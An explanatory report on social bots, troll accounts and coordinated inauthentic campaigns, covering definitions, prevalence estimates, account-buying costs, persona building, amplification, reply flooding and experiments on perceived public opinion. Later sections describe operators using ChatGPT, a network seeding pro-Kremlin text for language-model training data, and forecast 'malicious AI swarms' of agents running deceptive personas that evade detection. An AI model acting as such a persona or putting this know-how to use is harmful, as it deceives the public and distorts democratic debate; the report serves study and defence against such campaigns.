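# Social bots and coordinated trolling campaigns: how they work and whether user awareness helps

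## What social bots, troll accounts and coordinated campaigns are

A social bot is a social media account that is run at least partly by software and acts like an ordinary user. A troll account can look much the same, but a person runs it, posing as somebody else on behalf of a campaign. Either one is a fake account if it hides who runs it. Governments, parties, businesses and individual politicians have used such accounts, mostly to make a view or a person look more popular than they are, and sometimes to flood an opponent with abuse or noise. A coordinated campaign is a group of many accounts that act under common direction while appearing independent.

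People use the word "bot" loosely. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) traced its history in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* and found it applied to the crawlers that index the web for search engines, chat programs, home computers taken over by malware, and automated accounts on social networks. Articles about social media often open with the estimate that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, but the bots in that estimate are crawlers and similar programs, which never talk to anyone on a social network. The estimate therefore can't be used to judge how many of the accounts in a comment thread belong to real people.

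The word "troll" is also ambiguous. Harris (2023), in *Liars and Trolls and Bots Online*, distinguishes an older sense, someone who provokes others online for fun, from a newer one, someone who pushes a political line under an invented identity. People who troll for fun may do it now and then and under their own names, while political trolls, especially those working for a state, tend to keep up a false persona for a long time. Only accounts of the political kind are troll accounts as defined above. Journalists covering the 2016 US election often used "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, some Polish speakers also use "bot" and "troll" interchangeably, for manipulation whether or not it is automated.

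Researchers often call partly automated accounts cyborgs. The usual definition, "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", doesn't specify how much automation makes an account a cyborg, and nobody has settled on a threshold since. Someone who schedules a week of posts uses automation, and so does a broadcaster whose headlines go out automatically while an editor checks occasionally. In the 2017 British general election, some people volunteered to let software post political messages from their real profiles. Campaigns also hire poorly paid "clickworkers" to like and share on instruction. They do by hand what a bot would do, and they get past the filters because they are human.

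### Automation, deception and coordination

Much of the confusion about these terms goes away if one asks separately whether software does the posting, whether the account misleads people about who is behind it, and whether several accounts are acting together. Each of these can occur without the others.

| Example | Automated | Deceptive about who is behind it | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather bot whose profile states that a program runs it | Yes | No | No |
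| A provocateur who picks fights alone, under their own name | No | No | No |
| A fan group whose members all post at once | No | No | Yes |
| A paid commenter with ten invented personas | No | Yes | Yes |
| One automated account that poses as a satisfied customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A network of bots that pose as voters and repeat one slogan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many real bots are like the weather bot. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) mentions bots that circulate news, share research articles and make announcements for public services, and does not treat them as manipulation because they are open about what they are. The provocateur may be far more unpleasant to deal with than any bot, but the account is not part of a campaign and does not mislead readers about who is behind it.

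Fans are hard to classify because from outside they can look exactly like a coordinated campaign. Coda Story reported that in June 2020 followers of Korean pop music flooded hashtags such as #whitelivesmatter with music videos and GIFs to smother far-right messages. The same month, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend, which inflated the expected crowd and left rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this under its rules, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. They did mislead the Trump campaign, so whether this counts as deception depends on whom one thinks the rule should protect.

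Paid commenters are also difficult to classify. Malkamäki and colleagues treat arguing through extra accounts as a distortion of actors (who the participants are) and reserve "coordination" for interaction among several actors. By that definition, one employee with ten personas is not clearly coordinating with anyone. But a reader of the thread sees ten people who seem to have reached the same opinion independently, and it makes little difference to that reader whether one employee or ten wrote the comments. The definition given at the start requires common direction and apparent independence, so it counts both cases as coordinated campaigns.

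Researchers disagree about how to define coordination. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, surveyed 122 papers and found that most authors had borrowed a definition from Facebook, while the rest tended to define coordination as whatever their own detection method measured. One group looks for a "surprising lack of independence" between accounts, another for users who take the same action within minutes of each other, and another for shared intent. A test based on timing will flag fans who all post at once, but a test based on shared intent may not, since fans often join in without having agreed on anything.

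Deception is also hard to define. Mannocci and colleagues describe protesters who hid their identities from the police during the Arab Spring as inauthentic but harmless. Malkamäki and colleagues would call that misrepresentation only if the anonymous account's owner pretended to be someone they were not, and Harris takes nearly the same view of pseudonyms. Their definition seems better for judging accounts, because otherwise every user with a cartoon avatar and a nickname would look suspicious. The legal scholar evelyn douek argues in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020) that coordination and authenticity are both matters of degree, and that "actors of all stripes" will exploit the ambiguity.

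Astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support for a view, a product or a politician, is older than social bots and online trolling. The word is usually traced to Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas. In 1985, after receiving many letters against his plan to raise taxes on alcohol, he remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) retells the story without vouching for it and treats the concealed sponsor as central to astroturfing. By that standard, an organisation that poses as a private citizen is astroturfing even if everything it posts is true, while a politician who posts a falsehood under their own name is not.

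*Digital astroturfing in politics* (Kovic, Rauchfleisch and colleagues, 2018) defines online astroturfing more narrowly, as deceptive, strategic, top-down activity that political actors initiate and disguise as the spontaneous activity of individuals. This definition excludes fake product reviews, and Alloing and colleagues consider the restriction to politics too tight. The paper's distinction between those who initiate a campaign and those who carry it out is more useful. People who carry out an astroturfing campaign need not be paid, and some are sympathisers who believe what they post.

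### How the concern arose

These methods have been used in politics since at least 2010, when a small network of automated accounts smeared a candidate on Twitter during a special election in Massachusetts. A year later, bots in Russia clogged the hashtags activists were using to discuss the presidential election. Few people outside research paid much attention until the 2016 US election and the part played in it by the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that employed people to write under fabricated profiles.

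Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, told the US Senate in September 2018 that some 470 fake pages and accounts linked to the agency had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,500 advertisements between June 2015 and August 2017 (Sandberg, 2018, *Testimony of Sheryl Sandberg*). The pages these advertisements promoted had published more than 80,000 posts. Twitter notified over 1.4 million American users that they had interacted with accounts probably belonging to the agency. These figures measure activity and exposure, and do not show that anybody changed their mind.

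Facebook needed a rule against coordinated campaigns that did not depend on whether their statements were false. On 31 July 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that it had removed 32 pages and accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which it explained as building networks of accounts to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. The company said it did not know who was behind them, so a platform can evidently establish that accounts are deceiving people without knowing on whose behalf. The operation also involved real people. One of the pages, called "Resisters", had enlisted the administrators of five legitimate pages to co-host a protest in Washington.

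Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what such campaigns post "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic users, so the company judges behaviour instead of content (Gleicher, 2019). The same update narrowed the definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Sandberg had described it as fake and authentic accounts working together to mislead people, but from October 2019 the term covered only operations in which fake accounts were central, while spam and bought engagement fell under milder rules. CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) reported that Facebook had counted more than 150 such campaigns in over 50 countries between 2017 and May 2021.

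Researchers have criticised the narrowing of Facebook's rule. Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, concludes that activity the rule once covered can now stay on the platform. Using existing techniques for detecting such behaviour, the study mostly found media groups promoting their own stories, activists sharing memes, gambling promoters and scammers. Deceptive influence operations were a minority. Other platforms define the boundary differently. When Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against the Hong Kong democracy movement, appeared on several of them, Google and Twitter treated it as an influence or information operation, while Reddit decided it broke no rules. A platform's list of removed campaigns therefore depends on its own policy as well as on which campaigns exist.

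### How common fake accounts are

Published figures range from under 5 percent to 66 percent, mostly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from Twitter itself. Its annual report for 2021 put false or spam accounts at fewer than 5 percent of its "monetizable" daily users, meaning accounts that use the service on a given day in a form that can show them ads. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked about this figure, Twitter (2022) answered that it had reviewed a sample of accounts internally and applied its "business judgment". Outsiders could not check either step. A bot that posts through Twitter's programming interface and never opens the app sees no ads, so it would probably not be counted among these users. Twitter also had a reason to prefer a low number because it sold advertising by audience size, though that alone does not make the number wrong.

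*Online Human-Bot Interactions*, by Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), gives the best-known academic estimate, that between 9 and 15 percent of active Twitter accounts were bots. The researchers ran detection software on nearly 14 million English-language accounts, and the estimate varied with the mix of simple and sophisticated bots they used to train it. Unlike Twitter, they were counting automated accounts, so their method would miss most troll accounts run by hand. The software also missed some bots and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the real accounts in a test set. If that error rate held across Twitter, it could produce an estimate of that size by itself. Detection researchers also have a stake in the answer, though a smaller one, because their tools matter more when bots are common.

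Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, reviewed seven such studies and concluded that 9 to 21 percent of accounts, and 18 to 30 percent of content, came from spam or bot accounts. Ferrara calls the estimates reliable and robust, but this is hard to accept as it stands. At least five of the seven studies are Ferrara's own or joint work, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Several covered heated political events where one would expect bots to gather, including the 2016 US election and a leak of documents before the 2017 French election, so their results cannot be generalized to Twitter as a whole. The survey's table also credits the study of the 2018 US midterms with 99.4 percent accuracy, but that figure is the percentage of accounts Twitter had suspended among those the software could not score.

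The Pew Research Center found in 2018 that accounts with the characteristics of bots had posted 66 percent of all tweeted links to popular websites. This is a share of links rather than of accounts, and a few accounts posted a great many. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22 percent of links to popular news sites, against 6 percent for the 500 most active humans. Pew also counted automated accounts regardless of purpose, so its "bots" could well include a newspaper's own automatic feed.

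Some of the disagreement arises because some people count accounts and others count posts. If 5 percent of the accounts in a discussion are fake, and each replies a little over six times as often as a real one, the fake accounts write a quarter of the replies. One person could report 5 percent and another 25 percent for the same discussion, and both would be right.

The most recent figure is from November 2026, when WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported a study of online talk about the Georgia governor's race by Cyabra, a commercial firm that detects online manipulation. The firm said that in some periods, including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X (formerly Twitter) came from accounts it classified as inauthentic. This is a peak for replies in one political conversation, and it depends on the firm's own classification.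 The firm's chief marketing officer explained the findings to the station, and such firms gain customers when the problem looks large. Hundreds of the accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another, but Cyabra could not say who ran them or why they attacked both candidates.

Removal figures are no substitute for any of these. Facebook disabled 1.27 billion fake accounts between October 2017 and March 2018, but that total doesn't show how many fake accounts were active on a given day or how many people saw them. Anyone trying to judge whether a particular replier is fake would want the base rate, the share of accounts in that place and at that time that are fake. This share evidently varies a great deal between a local gardening group and the replies to a candidate in debate week, so a platform-wide average is a poor guide to either.

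## How a coordinated campaign is run

A coordinated campaign needs accounts, identities for them and an audience. Its operators then introduce a message, make it look popular and replace the accounts that platforms remove. Some campaigns also drown out other people's posts. Not every campaign does all of this, and often one party pays while contractors supply the accounts or the comments. Public knowledge of the process comes from platforms, AI companies, prosecutors and a few research groups, each of which sees only part of it.

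### Obtaining accounts

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, to check that a person is signing up. Vendors defeat the check with "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive the codes for paying customers. Researchers at Cambridge have built an index of what the vendors charge and analysed it in the journal *Science* in December 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the index covers more than 500 platforms and takes its prices from four large vendors at a time. The average prices for one verification in the year to July 2025 were:

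| Country | Price | Platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, and they suggest that regulating SIM cards would discourage manipulation. Such rules probably give limited protection to the country that adopts them, because a campaign can register a Facebook account wherever numbers are cheap and use it to post about politics anywhere. On Telegram and WhatsApp the phone number is visible, so a foreign one stands out. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, but the team found no such link on platforms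 like Facebook and Instagram. The researchers suspect that influence operations caused the increases. The prices fit that explanation, but buyers can't be identified from prices alone. An increase of 12 percent on 89 cents is about 11 cents, which would deter almost no one.

Buying a verification also doesn't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent of the time with another. Even so, at the average price for X, verifying 200,000 accounts would cost only about $20,000, so a huge bot farm does not imply a huge budget.

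Ordinary users see none of this. On most platforms only the company knows the phone number, network address and device behind an account.

### Giving accounts an identity and an audience

The operators of a campaign have to give new accounts convincing identities. On 9 July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two domains and searched 968 X accounts that belonged to a Russian bot farm. The operators used AI to invent people, many of them supposedly Americans, and used these identities to promote messages that suited the Russian government. According to affidavits in the case, Russia's state-run news network RT developed the system and the FSB, the country's security service, operated it. X suspended the remaining accounts.

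Russia is not the only country linked to such campaigns. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) described a network of more than 50 fake X profiles that used AI against the Iranian government. They judged that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran it. In 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory examined accounts on eight platforms that used deception to promote pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia.

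One group revealed how it builds personas when it asked ChatGPT to polish its internal work reports. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes the group, which probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. One report, about Facebook, recommended creating trustworthy characters with everyday lives and establishing them through lifestyle, professional and current-affairs posts. The accounts would then interact with one another so that the engagement looked natural. Elsewhere the group posed as Chinese immigrants in the US, including students, mothers, clerks and investors.

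Such an account may look like an ordinary person's until the subject changes. Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts* covered Clemson University research that linked 47 accounts on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. All of them began posting pro-Iranian messages after the US launched strikes on Iran. Anyone who scrolls back far enough can see a sudden change like this, but many real people also start posting about a war when it begins, and a single profile won't show that the same people run 60 others.

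### Planting a message

Language models make it easy to write and translate a message, but operators still have to get people to see it. When OpenAI exposed several operations in 2024, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, told reporters he thought AI had not helped operators with their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

One way around the problem is to join an argument that people are already having. The Chinese team described above had ChatGPT make comic strips about rising electricity prices, and accounts that were probably fake posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories about data centres. "The debate existed already," Nimmo said of this case in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Readers would have found little to object to, since the links were real and many Americans share the complaint, but they couldn't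 see who had made the comics or why.

Operators can also get a real publication to carry their message. OpenAI described two operations of this kind in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre on relations between India and Latin America. The centre employed local people who apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread so widely that officials denied them.

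Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes one such campaign. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. A reader in Warsaw had no practical way of knowing that the email was fake.

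The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also wrote batches of social media comments, which attracted very little attention. On a 1-to-6 scale of how far an operation spreads, OpenAI gave the Russian operation a 5, the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years and says those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. These are the company's own ratings, and the follower count doesn't show how many people read the articles. OpenAI also warned that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports to their superiors are a poor guide to what they achieved.

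### Amplifying it

Platforms tend to show a post to more people once it draws a response, so a campaign can use its own accounts to respond to its posts. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, described a network on X that supported the Iranian government and posted identical hashtags in coordinated bursts. Activity dropped sharply when Iran shut down its internet on 8 January 2026, which is decent evidence that much of the network was in the country. Some networks divide the work. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government in Tehran, reported that a research group called Golden Owl had found more than 7,500 accounts supporting the Iranian state, of which about 500 wrote the messages and more than 2,500 others reposted them.

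Campaigns sometimes supply both sides of a conversation. In 2025 OpenAI exposed a Chinese operation that wrote posts for TikTok, X, Reddit, Facebook and other sites, along with the comments replying to them. According to Connecticut Public (2025), some of its posts praised the Trump administration for dismantling the US Agency for International Development and others criticised it. To a reader, such a thread would look like an ordinary disagreement.

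Much of this effort gets little response. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333, or 84 percent, received no likes. But a few posts often draw most of the audience, so the typical post can be a misleading guide to a campaign's reach. The network FDD studied got little response to most of its posts and still collected more than 18 million views. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, counted over 1 billion views for two pro-Iranian networks on X in the first month of the 2026 war. One person can account for many views, and view counts don't measure how much such campaigns change opinion, which a later section covers. A user looking at a popular post can see the totals but not how many of the likes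 came from the people behind it.

### How the money works

Views and comments are for sale too. A 2022 study cited by the Cambridge researchers, and co-written by one of them, found that about ten euros bought roughly 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments for a typical post. Sellers don't need to share their customers' politics, and many customers aren't political and just want to look popular.

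Some platforms share revenue with accounts that attract a lot of attention, so anyone who can fake an audience, or provoke a real one, may get paid. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that fake accounts can also inflate the engagement figures that drive a platform's own revenue. They suggest paying nothing for content spread in this way, leaving fake engagement out of rankings and revenue sharing, and publishing audited figures for bot traffic. They guess that platforms will keep manipulation at a level users tolerate, without trying to eliminate it, because a platform would lose money if users left in disgust.

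Some political operations also have commercial motives. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity it reported in October 2026 looked like the work of a firm running a campaign for hire. In 2025, it described operators who produced both political content and advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. A user can therefore recognize that an angry political post came from a spam account without knowing whether anyone behind it cares about politics.

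### Flooding replies and search results

Fake accounts can crowd out other people's messages instead of promoting one of their own. The most extensive recent study of this is Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*, published in July 2026. Nine European public media outlets, including Austria's ORF, France 24 and the German news programme Tagesschau, analysed at least 17.5 million comments on their own accounts, mostly on Instagram and partly on Facebook, from April 2025 to March 2026. They looked for clusters of accounts linked by features such as matching text and timing. IIBSA, a research institute on antisemitism, helped classify the 4.2 million comments on Tagesschau's Instagram account.

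Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other subject. On 24 January 2026, more than 200 accounts posted the same sentence under a Tagesschau post, expressing hope that Iranian demonstrators would be harshly punished. Over 190 of them posted it within one minute. On 2 March, days into the war, 153 of the 414 comments under a post by ZDFheute, another German news programme, repeated a call for Muslims to take violent revenge on the West. Their actual cost is unknown, but at the 2022 price they would have come to about eight euros.

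The largest coordinated group, however, consisted mainly of real people. It supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, and left tens of thousands of comments, often copied from a template. Most of the outlets that found it judged that the majority of accounts belonged to Iranians abroad, though Tagesschau also saw some that looked automated. One hashtag with a lowercase "l" in place of the capital "I" in "Iran" appeared on the pages of six broadcasters. The repeated error shows that people or programs were copying from a common source, but sincere supporters also copy slogans.

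The outlets also found a campaign about the border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand, which most of their audience was not following closely. In July 2025, France 24's Facebook page received 7,000 comments blaming Thailand for the conflict, about 1,000 of them less than five seconds apart. Around 100 of the accounts were created on the same day, and many followed a page affiliated with Cambodia's ruling party, but the journalists could not establish a direct link to the party.

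Moderation filters had already blocked some offensive comments, so the study's data probably lack some of the worst material. The journalists also did not find out who was behind the networks. ORF came closest with a group of more than 180 accounts that first criticised Israel's military actions in Gaza and, over several weeks, moved on to antisemitic abuse that is illegal in Austria. ORF traced the same bots to an influencer who had bought comments from a Turkish agency, but did not learn who had ordered the antisemitic ones.

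Eurovision News Spotlight gives no figure for the share of all comments that were fake. The Pahlavi supporters, most of them real people, posted tens of thousands of comments, less than 1 percent of the 17.5 million comments. Yet copies of a single text made up 37 percent of the comments under that ZDFheute post, so here too the share in a single thread can be far from the average.

Flooding can also target individuals. In ARTICLE 19's *Iran: Meta must protect the Iranian #MeToo movement*, four rights groups described a sustained, paid campaign that filled activists' Instagram accounts with huge numbers of fake followers. The activists could see the followers arriving but not who had paid for them. Outsiders might think the activists had bought the followers themselves.

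Schroeder and colleagues note that "Pravda", a network that promotes pro-Kremlin material, duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They infer that its main audience is the programs that collect text to train language models. The design of the sites is good evidence of what the operators intend, but weaker evidence that the models have absorbed the claims. When bots clog a hashtag, as they did in Russia in 2011, anyone who searches for it can at least notice the noise, but somebody who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot is unlikely to trace it back to the network.

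### Replacing removed accounts

Campaigns expect to lose accounts. In its reports, the Chinese team discussed backup accounts and ways to keep platforms from linking its accounts to one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists the operation STORM-2035 under "recidivist influence activity", meaning it had returned after an earlier ban. Users may occasionally see traces of this. Swissinfo, one of the broadcasters in the comment study, found pro-Pahlavi accounts that had changed their usernames within two weeks, and some of their posts later disappeared.

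The public may learn little from a removal. In August 2026, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that it was unclear what X would do about the accounts, while TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had suspended those that broke its rules. X gave no details about the operators, how many people had seen the posts, or what the rest of the accounts were doing. According to TechSpot, at least two of the images X showed had already appeared in OpenAI's June report. X may have been showing old posts, or the network may still have been posting two months after OpenAI exposed it, since OpenAI can ban people from ChatGPT but can't remove their accounts on X.

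According to DiResta, who helped run this kind of research at the Stanford Internet Observatory, outside analysts are useful because they can follow a campaign from one platform to another. Platforms can see login patterns and network addresses, which outsiders can't, but these may show only that a network operates from China, not necessarily that the Chinese government directs it. Twitter used to give outside researchers data on the accounts it removed, but X did not do so in this case.

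X and OpenAI also have a stake in the subject. X's owner, Elon Musk, needs data centres for his AI business, as does OpenAI, which was itself a target of a related Chinese campaign. These interests don't suggest that the accounts were invented, but they are a reason to be careful about what the accounts prove. An August 2026 poll found that 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in the spring. X published no evidence that the 200 accounts caused the rise. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI said that the operation it found did not appear to have shifted public opinion.

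### What language models have changed

The best-known early botnet to use ChatGPT is "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that researchers at Indiana University described in 2023. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the accounts posted text written by ChatGPT alongside stolen pictures, and replied to and retweeted one another. They promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites. Software for recognising machine-written text could not tell the accounts from human ones, but the researchers could detect them by how they acted together.

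Since then, operators have used language models at nearly every step, asking them for invented profiles, translations, cartoons, comments in different voices, code to automate logins, and progress reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson, credited AI with helping the fake Iranian journalists write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. Other parts of the work have changed less, since models don't supply phone numbers or, by themselves, attract readers. Many operators still don't use them, and the accounts that flooded Tagesschau in January 2026 pasted one sentence 200 times. OpenAI concluded that the October 2026 operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier.

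Writing in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues expect a much bigger change from "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that could run a campaign with little human help. A single operator might control thousands of personas that find receptive communities, post at irregular times in suitable slang, test many versions of a message and stay for years. Detection would become harder because it usually depends on finding accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. The researchers describe the resulting harms as conditional and note that some developments could reduce them, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets.

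Their definition of a swarm has five parts, so one can compare it with the cases above.

| Part of the definition | What the cases above show |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Human teams planned long-lived personas |
| Shared goals, with varied tone and content | Models wrote varied comments, and operators chose the targets |
| Adapting in real time to responses | Operators planned to test topics and formats themselves |
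| Little human oversight | fox8 accounts replied to one another with ChatGPT, but the 2026 operators still wrote the prompts |
| Working across several platforms | Common well before 2026 |

None of these operations meets the whole definition, so the swarm is still a forecast, although Schroeder and colleagues argue that the technical parts, including agents that remember, plan and communicate, already exist. The lack of a known case is limited reassurance, because OpenAI can catch only people who use its own models. Anyone can now obtain open models, as Schroeder and colleagues note, and a campaign that ran one on its own computers would never appear in OpenAI's records. If the swarm also varied its behaviour as they predict, platforms would find it harder to spot.

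## How fake accounts change what people think the majority believes

Campaigns put effort into comment threads because people use them to judge what others think. Few readers of a news story see a poll on its subject, but anyone who scrolls down to the comments sees opinions and like counts. Ross, Chadwick and Vaccari (2021) argue that these comments and likes may shape people's idea of public opinion as much as polls do, even though they may not represent it. Journalists also embed popular posts in their stories, which spreads the impression to people who never opened the thread.

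A comment thread is a non-random sample of opinion. Fake accounts alter that sample, so a reader who trusts it will misjudge what most people think. This may change the reader's own view. It may also lead people who feel outnumbered to stop posting, which alters the sample again for later readers.

### A worked example

Suppose ten people regularly comment on a local news page, and six of them support a plan to close a street to cars. Four fake accounts then join in and oppose it.

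| What happens | Comments for | Comments against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten real people comment | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Four fake accounts add opposing comments | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| Two supporters stay silent under the next story | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| The platform deletes the fake accounts, but the two stay silent | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Real opinion is six to four in favor in every row. The forged comments cause about 17 points of the fall, and the other 10 come from two real supporters going silent. Deleting the fakes doesn't bring the thread back to 60 percent support, because the two have no particular reason to return.

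Fake comments that support the minority make it look like the majority once they outnumber the majority's lead. If the real count is six to four, three fake comments are enough, while a thread at 600 to 400 would take 201. Small threads are therefore the easiest to reverse, although at the 2022 price of ten euros for 200 comments, the larger one would also be cheap.

The example assumes that readers give every comment equal weight and that some outnumbered people go quiet. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though seldom in the same study.

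### From comments to an estimate of the majority

Psychologists' standard explanation for why a few comments can matter is that people tend to generalise from single cases to the group those cases seem to belong to, and that they think something is more common the more easily they can recall examples of it. Zerback and Fawzi (2016), in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence*, tested whether this happens with Facebook comments. They showed 364 people from a German online panel a short video of a young immigrant bullying a German boy. Most participants then saw a Facebook discussion of whether Germany should expel violent immigrants, with either two or ten comments that were all in favour, all against or evenly divided. A control group saw only the video. Participants then estimated what percentage of Germans, and of German internet users, supported expulsion.

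A fairly small number of comments considerably changed participants' estimates of what Germans in general think, which means they were drawing conclusions about a country from a few strangers on one page. The researchers made up the comments, so the experiment is a reasonable stand-in for a campaign.

In *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, Zerback and Töpfl (2021) placed forged political comments beneath online news items about Syria's use of toxic gas, the manipulation of the 2016 US election, and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, who had once worked for Russian intelligence. Again, a few comments were enough to shift readers' perception of public opinion in the direction the forger intended. Only one of three kinds of advance warning protected readers, and only for a short time. This is the most direct evidence that forged comments change what readers think the majority believes, and the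 use of three issues makes it less likely that the result is specific to one story.

An experiment on climate change shows the size of the shift more clearly. *Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019) analyzed responses from 393 Americans, drawn from a survey company's sample that was meant to match the population. Each participant read a blog post that either accepted or rejected mainstream climate science, followed by ten polite comments under ten invented names. All ten comments took the same side, which was chosen at random. Participants then guessed how many out of every 100 readers supported the post's basic argument.

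| Post | Comments agree with the post | Comments disagree with the post |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts climate science | 64.7 | 48.1 |
| Rejects climate science | 63.5 | 47.8 |

Ten comments that all opposed a post substantially lowered readers' estimates of how many people agreed with it, by about 16 points, whichever side the post was on. The drop would have been far larger if readers had taken the comments at face value. Even when a thread had no supporters, they guessed that nearly half of readers agreed with the post. Real readers evidently discount what they see, so the percentages in the worked example are an upper limit on what a trusting reader would conclude.

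No group read a post without comments, so the study can't show how much of the 16-point difference was a rise from agreement and how much was a drop from opposition. The threads were also unanimous, which real ones seldom are. Lewandowsky told Dolan (2019), in *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus*, that the team had deliberately begun with the strongest manipulation and did not know how many dissenting voices would eliminate the effect. That number is probably the most useful thing for people countering these campaigns to find out, because if one or two real replies are enough, answering fake commenters is worthwhile even for people who are badly outnumbered.

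Campaigns can forge votes as well as comments. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a single vote on a social news site whose users vote each other's comments up or down. They randomly gave some of more than 100,000 new comments one up-vote or one down-vote. A forged up-vote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final scores by 25 percent on average. Forged down-votes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them. The experiment measured how people voted, not what they thought most people believed, so it is only indirect evidence about perceived majorities. Still, it took place on a working site among people who didn't know they were in a study, unlike any of the comment experiments. It also suggests that a campaign may gain more by up-voting its own side's comments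 than by down-voting the other side's.

### From the perceived majority to a person's own view

Knowing that others disagree does not necessarily change people's minds. In the climate experiment, comments had no direct effect on beliefs about climate change in the full sample, and the post itself mattered more. Among people who read the mainstream post, average acceptance of climate science was 3.41 on a five-point scale after supportive comments and 3.40 after hostile ones.

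Lewandowsky and colleagues nevertheless found an indirect effect. Comments changed participants' sense of how widely other readers shared the scientific view, and those who thought it widely shared were more likely to hold it themselves. From this statistical model, they calculated that contrarian comments would lower acceptance by 0.13 points, enough to push some undecided readers towards rejection. They noted that a popular blog may have 1.5 million visitors.

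That calculation deserves caution, because the observed difference under the mainstream post was 0.01, not 0.13. The researchers also randomised the comments but not the participants' estimates of the majority, and people often assume that others share their opinions. Some of the link between "most readers agree" and "I agree" may therefore come from people's own views shaping their estimates, in which case forging comments would change the estimates without changing the views. Contrarian comments did directly lower acceptance of climate science among the 183 participants who spent a plausible time reading the comments. This evidence is more persuasive, but the researchers selected these participants by reading time, which the comments themselves may have influenced.

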